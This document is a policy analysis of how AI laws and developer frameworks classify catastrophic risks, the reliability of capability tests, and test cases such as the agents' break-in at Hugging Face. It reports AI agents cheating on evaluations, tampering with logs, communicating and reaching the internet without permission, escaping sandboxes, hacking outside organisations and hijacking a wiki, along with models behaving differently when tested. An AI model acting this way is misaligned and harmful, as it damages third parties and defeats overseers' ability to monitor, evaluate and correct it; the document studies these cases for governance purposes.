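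Entity-based regulation mainly determines which companies to supervise. Someone still has to find out whether a covered company's latest agent can, for example, break into a hospital network, and what safeguards that ability requires. The proposal could therefore replace a compute threshold, but not capability tests. It would work best for the few companies that spend the most, alongside narrower rules for cheap models with a particular dangerous ability.

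### How the companies' categories compare

The largest developers had revised their own categories several times by 2026. The table compares the EU code's four risks with the categories in Anthropic's policy of February 2026, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025.

| EU code | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
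| CBRN | Two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 (known) and CB-2 (novel) | Biological and chemical, with High and Critical levels; nuclear and radiological only under study | CBRN uplift |
| Loss of control | Opportunities for high-stakes sabotage; automated research and development | AI self-improvement; several related abilities under study | Automated AI research; exploratory levels for reasoning that could undermine human control |
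| Cyber offence | No separate threshold | Cybersecurity, with High and Critical levels | Cyber uplift |
| Harmful manipulation | No separate threshold | No category since April 2025 | Harmful manipulation, added in September 2025 |

The rows do not match exactly. Anthropic's sabotage threshold, for example, concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. This capability category therefore depends partly on use, because the same model could reach the threshold in a company that gives it wide access and stay below it elsewhere. A company may also address a danger without setting a threshold for it. Anthropic tests its models' hacking abilities and restricts some of them, but its policy did not define a level of ability at which particular measures become necessary.

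The companies disagree most clearly about manipulation. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its persuasion category and decided to deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Much of this is regulation by use. Five months later Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

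OpenAI's argument is reasonable. A persuasive message about vaccines may be good or bad depending on who sends it and whether it is true, so it is hard to name a level of persuasiveness that is dangerous in itself. But a ban on political campaigning works only if OpenAI notices the campaign, and a propagandist can present requests as ordinary marketing. With a capability test, the company could learn before release that its models had become much more persuasive. As signatories of the EU code, Anthropic and OpenAI must define a capability tier for manipulation in the framework they give the AI Office, even if their own policies have no such category.

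The EU code gives its signatories the same four headings, which partly solves the problem of incompatible tiers that Caputo and colleagues raised. Each company still chooses its own thresholds under those headings, so "tier 2" at one company could describe a much more dangerous model than "tier 2" at another.

### OpenAI's Critical designation for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's 2025 framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a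 High model, and for a Critical model it must also have them during development.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in the cybersecurity category on 5 February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes this as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model.

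The pause came more than three weeks before the designation. If OpenAI had waited for certainty, employees would have kept using a possibly Critical model under controls meant for a weaker one. A category that applies during development needs a rule for this period of doubt, and "cannot rule out" is a cautious one. It can also lead to unnecessary restrictions, since testers can rarely prove that an ability is absent.

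OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, two days after the designation. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen access to less restricted versions through a programme called Daybreak. The category did not prevent the release, but it determined who could use which abilities and under what controls.

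This arrangement lets defenders use Astra to find and repair flaws before criminals find them, but it relies on the filters that separate the public version from the full one. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) describes what an early version did when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

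Those results concern both what Astra can do and what it tends to do. OpenAI's cybersecurity levels describe ability, so a model that attacks only on request and one that sometimes attacks without being asked could both be rated Critical. The second model needs closer supervision, even when the customer is trustworthy.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the two weapons thresholds

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, after finding that it reached the CB-1 threshold but not CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help people, who may already be experts with money and equipment, to do the same with new weapons that could cause damage far beyond that of past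 catastrophes such as COVID-19.

The two thresholds need different evidence. For CB-1, testers can give novices or experts a known task and see whether the model helps them past the difficult steps. For CB-2, nobody can safely test whether a team could build a weapon that doesn't yet exist, so testers have to use substitutes. They can check whether the model improves experts' plans or solves harmless problems in biological design, for example, and then judge how much they can infer about weapons from the results.

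Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of another model, Claude Mythos 5, shows how much room this leaves for judgement. In the *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2. The two statements are compatible because expert help with known weapons differs from help with something new and far worse. But the model could already give significant help to one of the groups CB-2 covers, so the conclusion depended on the kind of weapon.

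In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. They include filters that block help with weapons, as well as tighter security against the theft of model weights. Anthropic's 2026 policy commits it to keeping similar protections for models that reach CB-1. Because it judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2, it did not have to show that these protections would also hold against a well-funded expert team seeking a new weapon.

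If the CB-2 finding is wrong, the model has too little protection against the attackers who could do the most damage. A developer that applied the "cannot rule out" standard from OpenAI's August announcement to CB-2 would probably classify more models as dangerous. It would also restrict more legitimate biology, since vaccine researchers need some of the same help that attackers would want.

### Anthropic's policy without the pledge to pause

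Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, both from February 2026. The new version relies on published safety plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports.

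Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. This is a problem for any promise a company makes alone, since a pause might reduce the risk from Anthropic's own models while leaving the total risk unchanged or even higher. But the old commitment was valuable because it applied when stopping would hurt the company. A promise to pause only when well ahead applies when a pause would hurt the company least, and the company decides for itself whether it is ahead.

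Under the 2026 policy, reaching a capability threshold still leads to testing, protections and public explanation, but the company no longer always has to stop if it lacks adequate safeguards.

SB 53 would let a company make such a change to the framework it publishes under that law, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU code, which Anthropic signed, is stricter, at least on paper. Signatories promise not to proceed with a model unless they have found its risks acceptable, with no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. But each signatory writes its own test of what is acceptable, so the strength of that promise depends on whether the AI Office is willing to challenge the test.

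## How reliably a capability category can be assigned

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5.5 to be below its higher weapons threshold. Both decisions relied heavily on tests, which can lead a developer to put a harmless model in a dangerous category or leave a dangerous model out. The risk of each mistake varies with the capability, because testers measure weapons uplift, cyber offence and autonomy in very different ways.

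### Weapons uplift

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report a controlled trial of uplift that they ran in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the methods. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous answers, so the trial measured the models' help rather than the companies' safeguards.

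The main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it.

Other results favoured the AI group. In that group 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. Because so few people had finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a lower chance of success with the models and a chance more than twice as high.

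Suppose a developer had set the threshold for its weapons category at a doubling of a novice's chance of success. The best estimate is below that threshold, but the interval includes it. The main result is also inconclusive. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the much lower rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

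The participants began with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available to them about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial is a baseline for later models, which may help more. Some of the obstacles could shrink. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which better models may get right, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, which people may learn to do. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

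Computer-based tests suggest much greater uplift, even for models of about the same age. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

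The two ratios are not directly comparable, because one compares accuracy on questions and the other compares success at laboratory work. But a developer that applied the doubling rule to the question sets would have put these models in the dangerous category, while one that applied it to the best estimate from the laboratory would not have.

Developers rely heavily on question sets and on red-teaming by experts, which cost far less than eight weeks in a laboratory. Both methods measure what a model knows better than they measure how much it can help a novice. Experts can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, but Hong and colleagues suggest that novices often can do neither. Expert red-teaming is therefore more informative about a threshold for skilled attackers than about one for beginners. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored the novices who used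 them, so a model's own score on a question set may overstate the help novices get today and still indicate what they could get with practice. Some developers run their own uplift trials, but Zhang and colleagues note that earlier trials had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Cyber offence

Cyber tests are easier to repeat, because a computer can run the same attack many times and record whether it worked. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 runs. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*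 reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10.

Ten runs are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%. If the two versions were equally good, a gap of this size would still appear by chance about 37% of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 runs and the earlier version had never completed.

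More runs would narrow those ranges but would not make the simulation more realistic. On AISI's simulated networks, the model starts with access. There are no active defenders or security software, and the model is not penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business networks, but it could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks still lacked those defences in July.

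OpenAI's High and Critical levels both refer to protected targets, so a complete takeover of The Last Ones doesn't show that a model has reached either level. A failure is also hard to interpret. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck on ordinary office computing in Cooling Tower, so its failure was little evidence of whether it could attack the industrial equipment beyond.

AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for faults in a real system, a test copy of AISI's own research platform. AISI reported several real problems, including an error in its cloud settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This is good evidence that models can find flaws in a defended system, but AISI's engineers directed the search, and the exercise did not measure whether a model could get past defenders by itself. The agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and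 Anthropic in 2026 did break into other organisations' computers, so agents can break into at least some real systems.

### Autonomy

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, mostly by timing contractors. It then has a model attempt the tasks (about 170 of them in late 2025, nearly all involving software) and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

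*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)*.

Here *t* is the time a person needs to do the task, and *b* describes how steeply the model's success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon*, *h*, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work in human hours, not how long the model can run.

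The success rate used to define a model's time horizon makes a large difference. METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. For an 80% success rate, it was 27 minutes.

How evaluators treat cheating can matter even more. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. Cheating meant exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbade. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table compares the results with an invented rule that puts every model with a horizon above 30 hours in a stricter class.

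| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Result under a 30-hour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below the line |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above the line |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | Above the line |

The model's class depends on the scoring rule, even when the tests are the same. Choosing a rule in advance would not fully solve this problem, because both intervals include 30 hours.

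Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model is useful, because a customer who wants working software gains nothing from a model that copies the answer. But a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly, and for a regulator worried about loss of control, finding a hole in a test environment is a worrying ability. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

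METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other test results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. The classification therefore depended more on expert judgement than on the measurement. The scoring rule had mattered much less seven months earlier, when METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Counting cheating as success raised that model's time horizon only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes.

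Even a precise horizon would describe performance on tidy tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI could replace workers or threaten society. He cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a computer can score every task automatically, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. OpenAI's internal data support part of this criticism. In its *Research acceleration* update of November 2026, OpenAI estimates that its agents succeeded at 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. On those figures, a horizon based on OpenAI's work would be shorter than about four hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what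 agents can do in practice.

Witkin's conclusion is too strong, because a test of tidy tasks can still show that one model is better than another. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled from 23% between March and October. But a threshold based on benchmark tasks would classify models as more autonomous than they are in ordinary research.

Anthropic has tried to measure the effect of automated research directly. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), under the policy Anthropic has used since July 2026, it reaches a threshold when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work, and AI plausibly explains the increase. METR spent more than two months examining the company's internal data and estimated that progress in October 2026 was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October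 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The true figure could be between 1.3 and 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, it was 1.9. METR's estimate was higher than the company's earlier estimate of 1.7 because METR included models that Anthropic had not yet released.

The estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, and its uncertainty extends well to either side. Anthropic wrote in a filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it. METR also cautioned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence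 METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question.

### Limits of capability tests

A test can place a model accurately only if the model passes some tasks and fails others. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both easy and hard tasks to find a model's limit. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so METR's estimate of about 12 hours had an interval from 5 to 66 hours. AISI had the same difficulty in May 2026, when Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest cyber tasks on every attempt. When a model passes every task, the results can show that it belongs in at least a certain danger category, but they can't rule out a higher one.

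Testers can write harder tasks. In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. Such tasks move the top of the scale somewhat further above what models can do. But people have to score them, which takes longer and leaves more room for disagreement.

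A category can also become wrong after a correct test, because people give models new tools, more computing time or further training. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on its simulated networks and expected Mythos Preview to do better with more. The improvement from April to May came from a later version of a model AISI had already tested, not from a new release. The software built around a model can reduce its performance. In 2025 METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have a horizon of less than an hour with OpenAI's Codex software, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes with METR's. An outside tester cannot be sure it has found the best setup, and METR relied on OpenAI's unverified assurance that OpenAI had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically.

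Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one.

### Treating doubt as danger

Developers can answer all this uncertainty with the "cannot rule out" standard that Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI to Astra.

The reasoning is easy to state as a comparison of costs. If *p* is the probability that a model is dangerous, extra safeguards are worthwhile when

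*p × cost of a missed danger > (1 − p) × cost of unnecessary safeguards*.

If failing to safeguard a dangerous model would be 99 times as bad as safeguarding a harmless one, a developer should add the safeguards whenever *p*, the probability that the model is dangerous, is above 1%. For a risk of mass death, the ratio could be much higher.

Few tests can remove that much doubt. Even if a model failed all 10 runs on one of AISI's networks, its true success rate could be as high as about 26%. It would have to fail about 300 runs in a row for a tester to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. A strict reading of "cannot rule out" would therefore put nearly every leading model in the dangerous category, and the rest would go there too because they have outgrown the tests.

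Besides restricting legitimate research and costing the company money, this makes the category less useful for telling models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family, from the flagship Sol to the cheapest, Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI then adapted the safeguards to each model's abilities, so much of the practical decision remained after it had assigned the shared label.

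A company that finds the rule too expensive can also relax its standard for ruling out a capability, without changing the threshold or announcing anything. A better rule would state in advance how much doubt is acceptable, for example by requiring the whole 95% interval to fall below the threshold. Under that rule, with the threshold set at a doubling, the laboratory trial would have put the mid-2025 models in the weapons category, even though the best estimate was only 1.4.

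### Errors in tests and errors in declarations

Classification by declared purpose avoids most of these measurement problems. An official can determine the purpose in an afternoon by reading the provider's instructions and advertisements, without making a statistical estimate. Officials can still disagree about the rule, as when European guidance and Korean practice treat the same CV-ranking tool differently, but they seldom have to argue about what the tool is for, because a company that sells recruitment software has to tell recruiters what it does.

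Larger samples and harder tasks can reduce the errors in a capability test, but testing can't make a provider's declaration of intended use more truthful. For example, a provider can take a chatbot out of the EU's high-risk class by rewriting its marketing.

Both methods also depend on a company with an interest in the result. The provider writes its own declaration, and the developer usually runs its own tests or decides what outside testers may see. A false declaration is often easier to expose than half-hearted testing, because customers can compare the declaration with the advertisements and with what the product does, while poor testing may leave no public evidence.

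The provider's declared purpose is therefore the more reliable basis for classifying the recruitment tool, and a capability test would add little. A declaration is almost useless for weapons because no provider declares them as a purpose. Despite its wide interval, the laboratory trial at least showed that mid-2025 models were unlikely to have tripled the average novice's chance of success at a typical task.

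## Which catastrophic risks each kind of scheme catches

A classification scheme catches a catastrophic risk only if it gives a duty to someone who can reduce that risk, and the duty starts before the harm does. Use-based and capability-based schemes each miss the risk in some of the six test cases, but rarely in the same ones.

### A pathogen made with a chatbot

In the first case, a small group asks a general chatbot for help with making a pathogen. The EU's list of uses, Korea's ten high-impact fields and Brazil's high-risk tier include nothing like this. Adding weapons to the lists would achieve little, because a use-case tier normally depends on the purpose a provider declares, and here criminals choose the purpose. An employer that turns a chatbot into a ranking tool takes on a provider's duties under the EU Act and has good reasons to comply, but a group planning an attack takes on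 no such duties and would ignore them anyway.

The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 barely change this. As the law firm Freshfields notes, a provider can no longer escape the high-risk class with just a line in its terms of service, but the uses it must exclude are still only those on the list. A provider that consistently rules out every listed use, such as recruitment and exam marking, stays outside the class even if its chatbot gives effective advice on growing viruses.

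The draft could have the accidental benefit of making some providers test how their assistants answer questions about weapons. If a provider advertises its assistant for every task at work, the assistant becomes high-risk as a recruitment tool, and the provider must manage its risks. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) notes that these include risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The authorities could argue that this covers questions about weapons. The duty to test would not start until December 2027, and it would end as soon as the provider removed recruitment from its marketing, although the assistant would still give the same answers about biology.

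The EU's rules for general-purpose models work much better here because they place the duty on the developer, however its customers intend to use the model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission if the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Officials can therefore learn about a large model before it is trained, provided the developer plans to put it on the EU market.

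Under the same guidelines, a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, but the European Commission does not accept safeguards, even the near-perfect guardrails that Hacker and colleagues discussed, as a reason to take a model out of the class. Safeguards count only as part of what providers of models in that class must do. This is clearly right for weapons, because safeguards that work today may fail next week.

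SB 53 and Korea's high-performance class also cover the chatbot, but only if its training reached about 10^26 operations. Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with less, would therefore have safety duties in the EU but none in California or under Korea's high-performance class. Brazil's definition of systemic risk could include a pandemic, because a pandemic would affect the right to life, but only if the developer thinks to look for the danger.

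An efficient model can be dangerous and stay below all these figures. The Commission can designate such a model individually, as it could have done with DeepSeek-V3. California's remedy is slower. According to the California State Assembly, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators to redefine which developers the law covers, but the legislature would then have to amend it.

### Specialised biological models

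Some models that could be relevant to pathogen risks cannot hold a conversation. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, and its partners released one such model, Evo 2, in February 2025. It was trained on DNA instead of text. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion units of DNA. The usual formula puts its training compute at about 6 × (40 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one forty-fifth of California's and Korea's thresholds.

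Models of this kind can already produce working designs. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. These viruses do not infect people, and Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. But they had also published the model's weights, so others can train it further on any data they choose.

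Lowering the EU threshold would not bring a model that reads and writes only DNA into the systemic-risk class, because the class contains only general-purpose models. Under its guidelines, the European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines give examples of models trained with 10^24 FLOP that are not general-purpose because they do only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess or modelling the weather. None of the examples concerns biology, but a DNA model seems to belong with them. The guidelines allow for exceptional models that are general without meeting the usual test, and critics could argue that designing genes, predicting mutations and composing genomes are distinct enough tasks for a DNA model to qualify. Unless that argument succeeds, the Commission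 cannot designate the model individually as a systemic risk.

The lists of uses do not cover this risk either. Biological research is not one of the EU's eight areas, and the Act excludes systems and models built and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that this exclusion is narrow because scientific research must be the only purpose of both development and use. A DNA model that a laboratory builds for its own biologists would still be excluded. Korea's government could add laboratory biology to its high-impact fields by decree, but the duties would fall on the companies that supply the tools, and a criminal can download a published model without going through a supplier.

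Either approach could avoid this gap. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, one-thousandth of its general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded it by a factor of about 22. The rule combined a compute threshold with the type of training data, much as Schuett had recommended combining elements of a definition. The order is no longer in force, and none of the five laws has a comparable rule.

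How much the gap matters depends on who can use these models. A novice who cannot keep cells alive gains little from a novel genome, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that many novices would get stuck at about that point. The tools help trained biologists more, which makes them most relevant to the danger that Anthropic's CB-2 threshold describes. They also become easier to use if a general AI agent can operate them. The EU rules partly cover this combination, because a recital that Uuk and colleagues reproduce lists a model's "access to tools" as a factor in systemic risk. The agent's developer should therefore test the agent with biological software attached, though the software's developer still has no duty.

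### A major cyberattack

Criminals who use AI to attack computer networks are as unlikely to register a high-risk use as those who want a pathogen, and providers don't market chatbots for extortion. The EU's list does protect some targets, because high-risk AI systems, such as those that help keep a power network safe, must be able to resist manipulation. This reduces the damage from attacks on listed AI systems, but most of what attackers target is ordinary software.

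The model rules address the attacker's tool. The EU code covers both an agent that attacks alone and an assistant that a gang directs step by step, while SB 53 covers only the agent. For the next few years, a skilled gang with a capable assistant may well be the more likely attacker, in which case the EU code is clearly better. Korea's high-performance class could apply to the same models above 10^26 FLOP. Coverage under Brazil's bill would again depend on what the developer expects.

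All these duties are weakest for a model whose weights are public. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon have abilities like those of its own most capable agents. If so, duties on a few leading developers may give defenders time to repair their systems but will not keep these abilities from attackers for long.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

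The third test case, in which a developer's agents act outside its control before release, happened in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) begins its account in May, when agents in a training run started leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, although OpenAI had not allowed them to communicate. They also found ways to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the managers who dealt with a later outage did not know what it meant. When the security team rebuilt the service in early July, it erased the notes without understanding their importance, and cybersecurity tests resumed.

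Agents soon created a new message board. They had been assigned a set of hacking exercises, and nearly all the ones they discussed were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents looked for answers on other companies' computers. From 11 July they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. Nobody had told them to do this. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible.

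METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in supposedly separate environments used the board between 7 and 13 July. They found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI explained that its version of the scoring program did not run the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

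Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to OpenAI's within days, according to TNW's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In April, a researcher had challenged an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer environment and send a message from outside. The model did so, then went beyond the challenge by finding a way to reach the wider internet, as KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports.

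### Which rules apply before a model is sold?

The EU AI Act's list of uses did not apply to the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI built the model for research and never planned to sell it. The Act excludes testing before a system goes on the market. That exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and the agents did reach the real world. But the Act defines such tests as deliberate trials of a system for its intended purpose, and the agents' escape does not fit that definition well.

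Lawyers disagree about the EU AI Act's rules for models. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the attack probably falls outside the Act's reporting duties, because they apply to models on the market and the attack took place during testing. He compares this with aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights.

Pistillo had argued a few months before the incident that the Act covers much of what developers do with unreleased models. A company that builds an AI system for its own use in the EU "puts it into service", so the Act applies to the system. Under a recital, a general-purpose model counts as being on the market once its developer has built it into such a system. On this reading, a company that used an unreleased model to do research or programming in Europe would already have the duties that come with systemic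 risk. Pistillo also doubts that work on better AI products is "scientific research" in the Act's sense. He points to EU chemicals law, where that phrase refers to work with small quantities under controlled conditions.

This is a plausible reading for models that a company already uses. It helps less with the Hugging Face attack, because Pistillo accepts that testing before internal use arguably falls outside the Act, and OpenAI was testing. GPT-5.6 Sol's role gives the Commission a firmer basis. OpenAI says agents running on that model copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. If OpenAI had already put the model on the EU market, its Article 55 duties applied, and they cover risks from development.

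Another case shows that a developer may report an incident even when its duty to do so is unclear. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mainly to pass messages to one another. OpenAI later sent the Commission an incident report, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The code of practice gives developers five days to report cybersecurity breaches and 15 to report serious harm to, for example, health or property, but it has no obvious deadline for agents that misbehave without causing damage. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and a duty to report is of little use until the developer notices the incident.

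SB 53 is the only one of the five laws and bills that clearly covers models a developer uses internally and has not sold. The law firm O'Melveny notes that large developers must regularly send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and they were unsure whether the attack met all its conditions. New York and Illinois use the same definition.

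The law's exclusion covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, while OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. KQED's claim that the law expressly excludes this kind of test therefore seems too strong. The investigators' August findings also strengthen the argument that the agents were deceptive, since agents that tamper with logs are trying to mislead somebody. But the agents' target was a scoring program, which a court might not regard as part of OpenAI's controls or monitoring.

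State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the attack. The bill's text partly supports him. Its definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was hurt, as long as the incident demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since asked California to strengthen SB 53.

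Korea's law applies to conduct abroad only if it affects the Korean market or users in Korea, and Brazil's bill would require tests before a sale. Neither offers much protection against a research model in California that is never offered to customers.

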